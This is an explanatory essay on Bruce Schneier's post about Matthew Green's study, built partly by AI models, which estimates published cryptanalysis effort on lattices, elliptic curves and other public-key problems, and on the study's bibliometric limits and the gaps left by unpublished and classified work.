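# Bruce Schneier on Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort

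## What Schneier posted and what he was pointing to

*Measuring Human Cryptanalysis Effort* is a short blog post that the American security technologist Bruce Schneier published on 15 October 2026. Cryptanalysis is the study of how to defeat cryptographic schemes or show that they are weaker than their designers claimed. The post links to bitsofwork.org, where Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, had posted an estimate of how much published research has gone into attacking each main kind of public-key cryptography. In public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret, which lets strangers communicate securely.

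Nobody has proved these schemes secure. People trust them because capable attackers have tried to break them and failed, which is a good reason only if the attackers tried hard. Green's site is an attempt to measure that effort.

### Two posts in two days

Schneier lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School and has written more than a dozen books. Over 250,000 people read his blog and newsletter, according to Schneier on Security's *About Bruce Schneier*. He is also an adjunct professor in Toronto, according to the Munk School's *Bruce Schneier* page. He designed the cipher Blowfish and co-designed Twofish, a finalist in the contest that produced AES, today's standard cipher. Green is a professor at the Johns Hopkins University Information Security Institute. He researches cryptographic techniques for protecting users' privacy, according to Lawfare's *Matthew D. Green* page.

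Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "cryptanalysis"* lists a July item on a benchmark of AI cryptanalysis, which Schneier thought "definitely something to watch", and a September item on an OpenAI model that deciphered a German Enigma message nobody had been able to read before. *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026), a four-sentence post from 14 October, links to three social-media posts in which Green discussed the potential for AI systems to vastly outperform humans at cryptanalysis. Schneier called the series "rather pessimistic" and himself "more optimistic", reasoning that cryptographers tend to over-engineer what they build. He added that he was trying to write this up in more detail.

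The link to Green's site followed a day later. The dates and wording don't really support reading this second post as part of an argument between the two men. The data on Green's site run to 9 October, five days before Schneier's first post, so the study did not begin as a reply to it. In the second post, Schneier takes no position on how AI compares with human cryptanalysts. He doesn't mention AI in his own words, and he left off the "AI" tag he had put on the previous day's post. The AI context comes from the surrounding debate and from the abstract, which takes up most of the post.

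That abstract comes from *How hard have we looked?* (2026), a working draft. The study began with roughly sixteen thousand candidate papers, which were sorted by the problem they attack and then converted into estimated years of research. According to the abstract, work on lattices has only recently overtaken work on elliptic curves, two of the kinds of mathematics on which public-key schemes rest. The abstract also promises to express the history as "inference budgets", roughly the cost of running AI models to do a comparable amount of research, given assumptions about their productivity. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, built the data pipeline, analysed the results and drafted the page, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Green chose the questions, made the main decisions about method and oversaw the rest. A commenter under Schneier's post, signing as Morley,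 complained that this left no way of knowing how accurate the study was, and wanted Green to explain what overseeing had involved.

In his four-sentence assessment, Schneier writes that there are a lot of caveats and names two gaps, both of which result from relying on published work. The metric leaves out academic cryptanalysis that never led to a paper and cryptanalysis that intelligence agencies do in secret. He concludes that "it's a good first stab at a metric of this sort."

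Both gaps he points out would make the true effort larger than the estimate. But according to the abstract, the estimates "may substantially overstate actual time spent", since a person who publishes only on lattices may still spend most of the week teaching. Nobody knows how much the two errors offset each other, and the balance may differ for each kind of cryptography.

Schneier's introduction describes the site as estimating "cryptanalyst-hours", which could mislead because nobody counted hours. Green's unit is the research-allocation year, which is one year of one researcher's published output devoted to a topic. According to a note on the site, this is not a recorded year of work. Green wants an order-of-magnitude comparison, of the form "this class of problem has received about N times the scrutiny of that one", and does not offer it as a rating of how secure anything is.

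### Why failed attacks count as evidence

The two broad kinds of cryptography are symmetric and public-key, and most secure systems use both. In symmetric cryptography, of which AES is the standard example, the two sides share one secret key. It is fast, but both sides must first obtain the same key. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), which Schneier co-wrote, describes the usual arrangement, in which symmetric systems encrypt the data and public-key systems manage the keys. When a browser connects to a bank, a public-key exchange produces a fresh shared key, a public-key signature confirms the bank's identity, and a symmetric cipher encrypts the data. An attacker who can defeat the key exchange obtains the symmetric key and can read the data, however strong the symmetric cipher is.

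The two kinds also differ in how much mathematical structure an attacker can exploit. Both Schneier and Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, repeat a remark by the wartime codebreaker Ian Cassels that cryptography is "a mixture of mathematics and muddle". A symmetric cipher is mostly muddle, with many rounds of scrambling and little structure that an attacker could exploit with a clever theorem. A public-key scheme needs a calculation that anyone can do forwards but only the holder of a secret can undo. That requires clean mathematical structure, which an attacker can also study.

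Each public-key scheme depends on a hardness assumption, the unproved belief that a given mathematical problem cannot be solved in practical time. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, calls these assumptions shaky. Schneier is less worried, but he concedes that they are unproved. In *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* (2026), he repeats a passage from his 2018 essay that describes proving the theories behind this one-wayness as "one of the great open problems in computer science". For example, a proof that factoring large numbers is hard would also settle the field's central question by showing that P differs from NP.

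Cryptographers typically prove a reduction, which shows that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a particular problem. A reduction rules out mistakes in how the designers put the scheme together, as long as the attacker stays within the model they assumed. It does not prove that the problem is hard.

That leaves experience. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI expressed the customary view in a joint statement of 5 December: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The Turing Award winner Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, likewise argues that stress-testing cryptography strengthens it. But a scheme nobody has examined is also unbroken, so being unbroken doesn't distinguish it from one that has withstood attack for forty years.

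Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a practical attack on a scheme exists. If the work done so far had a 90% chance of finding any such attack, its failure should lower that probability to about 9%. If the work had only a 10% chance, its failure should lower the probability to only about 47%. In general, a starting probability *p* falls to *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*), where *q* is the chance that the search would have found an attack if one existed. Green's study measures effort, but *q* also depends on how good the searchers were and whether they were looking in the right place, and a count of papers is a poor guide to either.

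### The problems themselves

The oldest family relies on the difficulty of factoring. An RSA user picks two large prime numbers at random, keeps them secret and publishes their product. A computer can multiply the primes in almost no time, but no one has publicly shown that they can recover them from the product at the sizes in use. In RSA-2048, the product is 2,048 binary digits long, or 617 decimal digits. Many website certificates and software signatures still depend on RSA.

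Diffie–Hellman key exchange, also from the 1970s, rests on discrete logarithms. Each party raises a public number *g* to a secret power *x* and publishes only the remainder after dividing by a large prime *p*. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover *x* from that remainder. This original version is now rare. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda describes it as essentially gone from the protocols that secure the web, in a commentary quoted in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026).

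Its successor applies the same idea to elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. A user adds a public point *P* to itself *k* times and publishes the result, *Q* = *kP*. The elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem (ECDLP) is to find *k* from *P* and *Q*. A 256-bit elliptic-curve key provides the same security as an RSA key many times longer, so elliptic curves are used nearly everywhere. P-256 and Curve25519 are the common ones. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, lists web browsing, messaging, crypto wallets and banking apps as uses. The signatures that authorise Bitcoin payments also rely on elliptic curves.

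Cook notes that a large enough quantum computer would solve all of these problems. No such machine exists yet, but the prospect has pushed governments and companies towards post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers and is meant to withstand attack by quantum ones.

The main post-quantum standards rely on lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problem is finding a grid point very close to a given position. Designers mostly use a version called learning with errors. An attacker sees a table of numbers *A* and a list *b* = *As* + *e*, with all arithmetic done modulo some fixed number, and has to recover the secret list *s*. The small random errors in *e* make this hard. Without them, it would be a set of simultaneous equations like those solved in school. In a plain lattice scheme, *A* is entirely random. In a structured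 one, *A* follows a repeating pattern, which makes keys much smaller but may also give an attacker something extra to exploit. ML-KEM, the key-exchange standard from the US standards agency NIST, is structured. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, typically alongside an older algorithm.

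Syndrome decoding is the post-quantum alternative to lattices. Engineers use error-correcting codes to repair messages that arrive with a few wrong digits, and a good code has structure that makes the repair quick. When that structure isn't visible, the repair is very slow. The attacker is given a table *H* and a result *s* = *He*, and must find a list *e* with only a few non-zero entries. Code-based cryptography dates from 1978, but few systems use it. In 2025, NIST chose one such scheme, HQC, as a back-up to ML-KEM in case lattice-based cryptography fails. Green's study covers two other families, isogenies and multivariate equations, for comparison.

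On 30 November, in the post about whether AI would break cryptography that week, Schneier ranked the problems by age: factoring and the original discrete logarithm are the best understood, lattices are a relatively new field, and elliptic curves are "somewhere in the middle". On 3 December he described the post-quantum algorithms in general as "far less cryptographically studied". In the abstract he had quoted seven weeks earlier, however, lattices have overtaken elliptic curves. Both claims can be true if "studied" refers to how long mathematicians have known about a problem, since a new problem can attract many papers quickly. But if Schneier's ranking is about the volume of published work, it contradicts Green's count for lattices and elliptic curves.

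### Bits, and what "broken" means

Cryptographers measure the work an attack requires in bits, where each extra bit doubles the work. Ten extra bits mean about a thousand times as much work, and twenty mean about a million times as much.

DES, the US government cipher of the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, which allows 2⁵⁶ (about 72 quadrillion) possible keys. In early 1998, a search of those keys recovered one message using spare time on computers connected to the internet. An article on Schneier on Security quotes a Justice Department official as saying that the job took 14,000 Pentium computers four months. If the key had been ten bits longer, the same machines would have needed more than 300 years.

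People often confuse key length with bits of work. For a good symmetric cipher the two are roughly equal, because trying every key is about the best an attacker can do. Public-key schemes have much faster attacks. The standard general-purpose attack on P-256 takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of the number of keys, so breaking a 256-bit curve takes about 128 bits of work. The usual estimate for RSA-2048 is about 112 bits.

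Designers choose these sizes to leave a security margin, which is the strength a scheme has beyond what the best known attack can overcome. This margin makes the word "broken" confusing. As Schneier explained on 3 December, cryptographers call an algorithm broken if it is weaker than expected, even when nobody can use the weakness against a working system. If a new method took 20 bits off a 128-bit scheme, an attack would need about a million times fewer steps. The paper would be celebrated, and cryptographers would call the scheme broken. But the attack would still take 2¹⁰⁸ steps, which is over four quadrillion times the work of the DES search if each step takes the same work.

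Some publishable results are even further from practice. At the end of November Anthropic released a method for attacking ML-KEM and its companion signature standard, ML-DSA, with a quantum computer. Martin reports that a review panel of cryptographers called the attack "galactic", their word for an algorithm that has a theoretical advantage but needs an impossible amount of computation. The attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, even against the standards' weakest settings.

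The distinction is less comforting for data that has to stay secret for a long time. In the announcement that prompted Schneier's post of 3 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A weakness that exposes no traffic today may lead to one that does, and adversaries could then read what they had already collected.

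Elliptic curves are the current example. Schneier added to the same post that a reliable source had told him P-256 was "broken", in the cryptographers' sense, though he did not know the details. Two days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) pointed out that Bitcoin's owners therefore could not tell whether the mathematics behind their signatures was affected. By 8 December, Tangermann had relayed a *New York Times* report that the weakness was in elliptic curves. Nobody has said publicly how many bits of security it removes.

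## Counting published papers and the people who wrote them

Green's study covers several families of public-key cryptography, but most readers will look for the comparison between elliptic curves and lattices, because the web is moving from the first to the second. The study turns bibliographic records into a list of papers, matches the papers to people, and converts those people's publication lists into years. Errors can occur at every stage. Most won't change the comparison if they affect both families about equally, so the main concern is errors that favour one family.

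### From four databases to 2,877 items

*How hard have we looked?* draws on four databases. ePrint is the preprint server of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), where cryptographers post papers before publication or instead of it. DBLP indexes computer science, zbMATH indexes mathematics, and OpenAlex is an open database covering all fields. Using several makes sense because work on these problems is scattered. A number theorist's improvement to factoring might appear only in a mathematics journal, and an attack on a newly proposed scheme might be posted only on ePrint.

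The same paper can appear in all four databases, sometimes under a slightly different title, so anyone who doesn't merge the records will count it more than once. OpenAlex can also hold several entries for one paper. *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* (2025) included a test on 900 American scholars, and for 391 of them OpenAlex returned multiple entries for the same title.

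The pipeline screened the records by keyword, which left roughly sixteen thousand candidates by the study's count. A keyword screen only finds papers that use the expected words. Learning with errors got its name in 2005, so the screen can find earlier work on the underlying lattice problems only through other terms. Syndrome decoding is difficult for a different reason: engineers have published on error correction for decades without cryptography in mind. A broad search brings in many irrelevant papers, which later steps can remove, but a narrow search misses relevant papers that later steps can't recover.

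AI models then classified the candidates against a written rubric. In a second pass, they reviewed the accepted papers, the borderline cases and a sample of the rejected papers. The main results are based on 2,877 items, or about 18% of the candidates.

This procedure is better at removing papers that don't belong than at recovering ones that do, because a wrongly accepted paper got two reviews and most wrongly rejected papers got only one. Roughly 13,000 candidates were left out of the main results. If 2% of them (an invented figure) were cryptanalysis that should have counted, the study would be missing about 260 papers, or 9% of its present total. The ratio of lattices to ECDLP would still be right if the missing papers split between the two in the same proportion as the papers the models kept.

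Some papers cover more than one problem. The study splits the count for these, so a paper that dealt equally with lattices and syndrome decoding would add half a paper to each. Otherwise, a general survey of attacks on post-quantum schemes could count as a full paper for each of several problems.

Each point in the chart of papers per year is a three-year average. The data for 2026 are incomplete, and the chart omits papers with no recorded date, although the totals include them. A dip at the right-hand edge therefore doesn't mean that people have lost interest in a problem.

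### From papers to research-allocation years

A count of papers gives a two-page note the same weight as the result of ten years' work. To get closer to effort, the study also estimates how many people worked on each problem and how much of their output went into it. It groups 7,613 authorships, each being one person's name on one paper, into about 3,240 people, though some identities remain unresolved. The average is 2.3 authorships per person, so most of these people either published little or published much of their work on other subjects.

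The study then estimates the share of each person's papers that are about a given problem, using a moving five-year window. If *c* of someone's *n* papers in the window for a given year are about lattices, that person contributes *c*/*n* of a research-allocation year to lattices for that year. The total for lattices is the sum of these shares over all people and years.

A hypothetical researcher who publishes ten papers in five years, four of them on lattices, has a lattice share of 0.4. If that share stays the same throughout, she contributes 0.4 of a research-allocation year each year and 2.0 in all. A colleague who publishes only on lattices contributes 5.0 over the same period, even if he spends most of his week teaching.

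Now suppose she spends only half of her working time on research and the rest on teaching and administration. Her 2.0 years then become 1.0. The site's *career-adjusted* view makes this kind of correction by multiplying each share by the fraction of time that a person at that career stage is assumed to spend on research. Nobody has validated these fractions against records of how the researchers spent their time. The adjusted figure is probably closer to real working time than the unadjusted one, but it is still a proxy.

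The study assumes a minimum rate of publication to limit the credit given to people with very few papers. Someone whose only paper in five years is about lattices has a share of 100%, so the rule taken literally would give them five years of credit for a single paper. If the minimum were one paper a year (again an invented figure), this person would count as having written five papers, and the credit would fall from five years to one.

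The study has no career data for some authors, so it assigns an assumed amount of effort to each of their papers. Both the basic and the career-adjusted views do this. The estimates for these authors are therefore paper counts in different units, and the more such authors there are, the less useful the author-based totals are as a check on the paper-based ones.

For these reasons, "cryptanalyst-hours", the term Schneier used when he introduced the site, is looser than Green's unit. At 2,000 working hours a year, the invented researcher's record comes to either 4,000 or 2,000 cryptanalyst-hours, depending only on what we assume about teaching and administration. We can't tell from either figure whether she spent a weekend on each of her four lattice papers or most of the five years on all of them.

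### What the count found

As of 9 October 2026, lattices had about 1.7 times as many research-allocation years as ECDLP. Factoring and the original, finite-field discrete logarithm problem together still had more than lattices, but their combined total doesn't show that either one alone did.

The cumulative total for lattices overtook the total for ECDLP in 2017 by the main count of papers and in 2019 by author output. In 2017 lattices had more papers but still fewer research-allocation years, so the average ECDLP paper up to then must have represented more estimated research time than the average lattice paper. One possible reason is that people who worked on ECDLP published less overall, which would make each paper a larger share of their output.

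The figures also imply that much of the lattice work is very new. Suppose both totals stood at 100 when they crossed in 2019. The ECDLP total can only have grown since, so it is now at least 100, and the lattice total is at least 170. At least 70 of the 170, or about 41% of the estimated work on lattices, therefore came after the crossing. This partly reconciles the count with Schneier's description of lattices as a relatively new field. Researchers have done plenty of work on them, but others have had less time to check it and build on it.

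The ratio of 1.7 depends on the counting method and the database, and it ranged from roughly 1.3 to 2.6 across those the study tried. Lattices came out ahead every time, which is some reassurance that the order is right. The range shows only how the ratio changes with the analyst's choices. It is not a confidence interval, which would come from a statistical model of how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. A flaw common to all the versions, such as a keyword list that misses half the older ECDLP papers, would not widen the range.

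The main finding is that lattices and elliptic curves have received about the same amount of published scrutiny by Green's order-of-magnitude standard, since the ratios of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.6 are all well below ten. The study was not designed to be precise enough to show that lattices have passed ECDLP.

Even if the ratio were exact, it would justify only a modest difference in confidence. Suppose that the work on elliptic curves so far had a 50% chance of finding any practical attack that exists, and that an extra year of research is equally productive against either problem. With 1.7 times the effort, the chance for lattices would be about 69%. Someone who initially thought each attack 50% likely to exist should then lower that to 33% for elliptic curves and 24% for lattices. At the ends of the study's range, the lattice figure would be 29% or 14%. The 50% figures are invented, and the assumption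 of equal productivity is the shakiest part. If one problem is easier to make progress on or attracts better mathematicians, that could easily outweigh a difference in effort of this size.

### Unequal papers and blurred topics

Measuring people rather than papers doesn't remove the problem of uneven quality, because the shares still treat all of a person's papers alike. If the invented researcher's lattice papers took her three years and her six other papers took a few weeks each, her share of 0.4 is too low, and it is too high if the lattice papers were the quick ones. These errors may average out across thousands of people, but not if lattice papers generally take more or less work than their authors' other papers.

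The count also includes papers whether or not they are correct. The site lets readers restrict the charts to ePrint and DBLP, with a warning that this narrows the sources but doesn't mean the papers are correct or peer reviewed. Published analyses of attacks have sometimes contained errors that nobody noticed for years. Including mistaken attacks is reasonable when measuring effort, because they took real work, but less so when estimating how likely the field was to find an attack that works, which is what people want to know.

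Researchers also produce things other than papers. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), based on a survey of researchers, reports that they most commonly aim to produce journal articles, but those who concentrate on articles for their peers are less likely to focus on books or on products for people outside academia. In cryptanalysis, the other outputs include attack software and large computations. A team might spend two years making an attack run ten times faster and get one paper out of it, and work that led to no paper isn't counted at all.

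Deciding which problem a paper belongs to can also be difficult. A paper full of lattices may be an attack on RSA, because cryptanalysts use lattice methods against some badly chosen or partly leaked RSA keys. An attack on an isogeny-based scheme may have no bearing on ECDLP, even though these schemes use elliptic curves. An improved general method for finding short vectors in lattices helps against both structured and plain lattice schemes, even if its author never mentions cryptography. A rubric can settle such cases by rule, for example by assigning each paper to the problem it makes easier to solve. Two sensible people could still write different rules, which would assign some papers to different problems.

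The boundary between cryptanalysis and ordinary mathematics probably matters even more. People studied factoring and the geometry of lattices long before anyone built cryptography on them, and some of that work would have exposed an easy attack if there had been one. If the rubric counts only papers with a cryptographic purpose, it leaves out more of the work on older problems than on newer ones. If it counts any relevant mathematics, the boundary becomes very hard to draw.

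### Matching names to people

The author map only works if each identity in it corresponds to one real person. Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni (2026), in *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation*, distinguish two errors. *Lumping* merges the papers of different people into one profile, and *splitting* spreads one person's papers over several. They note that the two errors can differ in their consequences. In a measure based on shares, the difference is large. The table below shows how each error would affect the invented researcher with four lattice papers out of ten, ignoring the minimum publication rate.

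| How the database records her | Calculation over five years | Lattice research-allocation years |
|---|---|---|
| One correct profile | 4/10 × 5 | 2.0 |
| Two profiles, each with two lattice papers and three others | (2/5 + 2/5) × 5 | 4.0 |
| Two profiles, one with all the lattice papers | (4/4 + 0/6) × 5 | 5.0 |
| One profile shared with a stranger who wrote 30 papers on other topics | 4/40 × 5 | 0.5 |

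Splitting one researcher into several people inflates the estimate because each counts as a whole person. Lumping the researcher together with someone else usually shrinks it, since the lattice papers become a small part of the other person's career. The same four papers can therefore yield estimates from half a year to five years.

Both errors occur in OpenAlex, one of the study's four sources. *OpenAlex* (2025), a review of the database, describes duplicate profiles as common and gives the example of the Nobel-winning economist Claudia Goldin, whose publications are split across three profiles. In the test on 900 American scholars, *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark* found 54 with more than one identifier and 108 with none. At the other extreme, *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports a profile under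 the name Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications and a jumble of aliases and institutions. A cryptographer's lattice papers would contribute almost nothing if they ended up in a profile like that.

In *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, Porter (2026) ran a broader test, comparing two databases, OpenAlex and Dimensions, with the publication records that 30 universities and research institutions keep for their own staff. The institutions' records confirmed 50.4% of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to the matched researchers, against 69.6% for Dimensions. Porter works for Digital Science, which makes Dimensions. The test also covered only journal articles, whereas cryptographers publish a great deal at conferences and on ePrint. An unconfirmed attribution may still be correct, since the institution's records may be incomplete. The result therefore doesn't show that half of Green's author map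 is wrong, but it does suggest that anyone who uses OpenAlex's profiles without checking them should expect a lot of errors.

Those errors could affect the comparison between lattices and ECDLP. Porter observes that random mistakes matter less in large totals than systematic ones do, and that lumping is systematic. It mostly affects people with common names, who may be concentrated in particular countries and perhaps in particular fields. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* notes that automatic matching has particular trouble with Chinese names. If Chinese researchers make up a larger share of lattice authors than of ECDLP authors, lumping would hide more lattice work, and the true ratio would be higher than 1.7. Splitting would have the opposite effect if it affected lattice authors more often.

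Green's study has its own author map, so it doesn't necessarily repeat every mistake in OpenAlex. The map covers 3,240 people, few enough that someone familiar with the field could check the few hundred who contribute most to the totals and notice most of the serious errors. But the share also depends on each person's papers outside cryptanalysis, which are harder for a cryptographer to recognise. Errors in that list make the share wrong even if the list of cryptanalysis papers is correct.

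### More names on each paper

Research teams have grown, and lattice papers are on average newer than ECDLP papers, so lattice papers probably have more authors. A measure that adds up people might therefore seem to favour them.

Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, studied this growth using the records of more than 200,000 early-career researchers between 1996 and 2024. Recent cohorts had their names on more papers than earlier ones, but they worked in much larger teams. After dividing the credit for each paper among its authors, Leibel found that output per person had stayed level or fallen in all five fields examined. Measuring effort by the raw number of papers on researchers' CVs would therefore show growth that had not occurred.

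The research-allocation year largely avoids this mistake because it counts each paper as a share of each author's yearly output. If 100 researchers write 100 papers a year, each working alone, each paper takes one person's year. If they write the same 100 papers in teams of four, each researcher has four papers a year, so each paper counts as a quarter of a year for each of four people, which still adds up to one year per paper.

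The correction fails when authors work in teams of a different size on this topic than on others. If a mathematician who usually writes alone joins a six-person lattice paper, it counts as a full paper in her share, though she may have contributed only one lemma. Leibel notes that studies consistently find that a few co-authors do most of the work. For authors without career data, the study assumes an amount of effort per paper, which could also reintroduce the bias if every co-author is assigned the same amount regardless of team size.

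Bibliometricians, who study publication statistics, don't agree on how to credit papers with several authors. In *full counting*, every author gets one credit for a paper, and in *fractional counting* the authors share a single credit. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) found no general consensus on which to use, although most of the studies that compared them leaned towards fractional counting. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) cites an examination of 99 bibliometric studies, which found that a different counting method could have changed the results of two thirds of them. It therefore counts in Green's favour that his site reports a range and that lattices stay ahead throughout it.

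### Share of output and share of time

The problem behind the abstract's warning about overstated time affects research on science generally. *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), a survey of professors, points out that the time researchers spend on research is very hard to observe. Many studies have therefore assumed that all researchers have the same amount of research time. The basic version of Green's measure makes a similar assumption. If a person publishes only on lattices, it counts each year as a full year of effort, whatever else the job involves.

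*The Link Between Large Scientific Collaboration and Productivity* (2024) gives rough figures for how much of their time physicists spend on research. Graduate students and postdocs spend 70–90%, while associate and full professors generally spend 30–60%. At universities that focus on teaching, the share may be only 20–40%. If cryptographers are similar, the basic measure overstates a student's research time by perhaps a quarter and a senior professor's by a factor of two or more.

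This affects the ratio only if the two problems attract people at different career stages. Using the middle of each range, a student's research-allocation year contains about 80% of a working year and a senior professor's about 45%. If only senior professors worked on lattices and only students worked on ECDLP, the ratio of 1.7 would fall to about 0.96, making the two problems nearly equal. If the roles were reversed, it would rise to about 3.0. The real difference in career stages must be far smaller than in either of these extreme cases, so teaching and administration alone are unlikely to account for the lattice lead. They could still make the absolute totals wrong by a factor of two.

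On the other hand, Green's measure will understate the effort that went into a problem if the problem attracts unusually driven people. The measure depends only on how people divide their output among topics, so someone who works 60 hours a week on lattices and publishes eight papers a year counts as one year of effort, the same as someone who works 35 hours and publishes two. *The European research elite* (2025) compared the most productive tenth of academics with their colleagues in 11 countries and found that the top group worked longer hours in every one. This gives some support to the general idea that more output reflects more time.

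Treating a topic's share of papers as its share of effort also assumes that people divide their time between topics in the same proportions as their papers. This is least likely to hold for the hardest problems. A researcher might spend most of a year seriously trying to solve ECDLP, get nowhere, and publish three papers on easier subjects. Her publication record would show no work on ECDLP that year. People rely on such failed attempts when they trust a scheme, but this measure is poorly suited to finding them.

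### AI models as the analysts

Green discloses his own part in the study in a single sentence. He takes responsibility for the design but doesn't say how many of the AI models' classifications he read or how often he overruled them. Morley complained under Schneier's post, partly about this and partly about crediting models as though they were people.

Another commenter, Clive Robinson, replied that uncertain accuracy has always been a problem with human work too. People make mistakes, he wrote, and some distort the truth for their own advantage, which is one reason science and engineering have a review process. He added that processes with a random element, such as language models, have an uncertainty that nobody can remove completely. The usual way to reduce it is to run the process several times and average the results, which is expensive.

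Robinson is right that human authorship guarantees nothing, since a graduate student sorting sixteen thousand papers will get tired and make mistakes. But his reply doesn't answer Morley's question, because if all work needs review, it matters what review this work received. Repeating the process would help with only some kinds of error. If a model labels a paper correctly four times out of five, a majority vote over several runs will usually be right, but if it misapplies the rubric in the same way every time, every run will produce the same wrong label. The study's second pass has the same weakness to the extent that the models reviewing the labels make the same mistakes as the models that assigned them.

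Cryptanalysis by AI models can be easier to check than these labels. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (July 2026), Green wrote about two attacks that an Anthropic model had found and remarked that checking what AI systems produce has become the bottleneck. Attacks are relatively easy to check because one can often run them on a small example, but no such test can confirm that a 1994 paper on elliptic curves is number theory and not cryptanalysis.

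The site gives outsiders a way to check its work. It links to a public GitHub repository and to a methodology page with the rules, exclusions and corrections. Readers can also display the data behind the charts. This is more than many human-written bibliometric papers offer. Nobody appears to have published an independent check yet.

Such a check would not take long. Porter cites logs of nearly 400,000 decisions on a platform for reviewing medical and scientific literature, where people took an average of 35 seconds to judge whether an abstract was relevant. At that speed, one person could go through the sixteen thousand candidates in about four working weeks. Deciding which hardness assumption a paper attacks is harder than judging relevance, and a doubtful case may require reading the full text, which one team in Porter's sources put at about fifteen minutes. But a cryptographer could start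 by labeling a random sample of 200 candidates without seeing the models' answers, which would take about two hours at 35 seconds each and perhaps a few days with careful reading. If she disagreed with the models on ten of them, the true rate of disagreement would probably be between about 3% and 9%. To test the lattice lead, she would need separate samples for lattices and elliptic curves, because an equal error rate in both would hardly change the ratio.

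## Work that was never published

Even a perfect check of the labels would leave the two gaps Schneier named: unpublished academic work and secret work by intelligence agencies. They affect confidence differently, because an academic who breaks a well-known scheme usually wants to publicize the result, while an agency wants to keep it secret.

The earlier formula for learning from failed attacks holds only if anyone who found an attack would announce it. If they would announce it with probability *r*, and no attack has appeared, a starting probability *p* that one exists falls to *p*(1 − *qr*)/(1 − *pqr*), where *q* is still the chance that the search would have found it. For academics *r* has been close to 1, so their unpublished failures are evidence even though nobody can count them. If an agency had a 90% chance of finding any practical attack on elliptic curves but only a 5% chance of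 admitting it, its silence would lower a starting probability of 50% only to about 49%. That would be true even if the agency had spent more years on the problem than every university combined.

*r* may also be falling outside the agencies. According to SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), AI companies have apparently been talking quietly to the NSA about attacks their models found. Soghoian understands that those who know the details are sworn to secrecy (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026).

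### Failed attacks

In *Cryptographic competitions*, a survey of the contests that select standard algorithms, Bernstein (2024) writes, "As academic cryptographers, we're paid primarily to produce publications." Failed attacks are rarely published, partly because they are hard to interpret. If someone spends six months looking for a faster attack on P-256 and finds none, she has shown only that she couldn't find one. To publish a paper, she would have to prove that her approach can't work, which may be harder than the original problem, or settle for attacking a weakened version.

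People routinely attack versions of symmetric ciphers with fewer rounds of scrambling, and the designers cite the results in their own favour. Bernstein designed the cipher Salsa20 with 20 rounds and recalls how good it sounded to say that nobody could break 12 rounds, or even 8. Public-key problems also have easier versions, such as smaller keys and unusual curves, but not all of these problems offer the same supply of publishable partial results.

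Unpublished work could distort the comparison between lattices and elliptic curves. An attack on a lattice scheme has several components, and a modest improvement to any of them can be enough for a paper. The general attack on a well-chosen elliptic curve leaves less to improve, so more of the people who try probably find nothing to publish. Suppose half of all serious work on lattices leads to papers but only a quarter of the work on ECDLP does (both figures are invented). Green's ratio of 1.7 would then correspond to a true ratio of 0.85, meaning elliptic curves had received slightly more work than lattices.

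There are also reasons to expect the opposite. NIST's post-quantum contest began with 69 submissions, many of them based on lattices. Bernstein points out that a limited number of experts are able and willing to do public security analysis, and that they must divide their time among a huge number of proposals. An expert who spends a week on one submission, finds nothing and moves on to the next leaves no record. Crowding also hides work, because if three teams pursue the same idea and one publishes first, the other two may drop it. If these effects are strong enough to reverse the two invented rates, the true ratio becomes 3.4.

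Duplicated work adds a lot to the total effort but little to the chance of finding an attack, so even a correct total could be misleading. I don't see how anyone could tell from publication records which bias is larger. It might help to survey researchers about how much time they spent on each problem in the past five years without publishing anything.

Experts also leave suspicions unpublished, and these ought to lower confidence in an algorithm. Bernstein observes that public advances in attacks usually start when an expert notices a dangerous structure, often before anyone can exploit it. He organised CAESAR, a contest for ciphers that both encrypt a message and detect tampering, and recruited 17 cryptographers to choose the winners. He promised they could cite public analyses without publishing their own, because he thought forcing them to publish would discourage people from joining.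 He imagines an expert who gives an unbroken algorithm a 60% chance of being secure, but keeps the number private to avoid complaints if somebody later breaks the algorithm. A bibliography would list no attack on that algorithm and would not include the expert's doubts.

### What the secret side knew

*How hard have we looked?* leaves classified effort out of its figures and discusses it separately. The classified cases that have become public give some idea of how much effort the figures could leave out.

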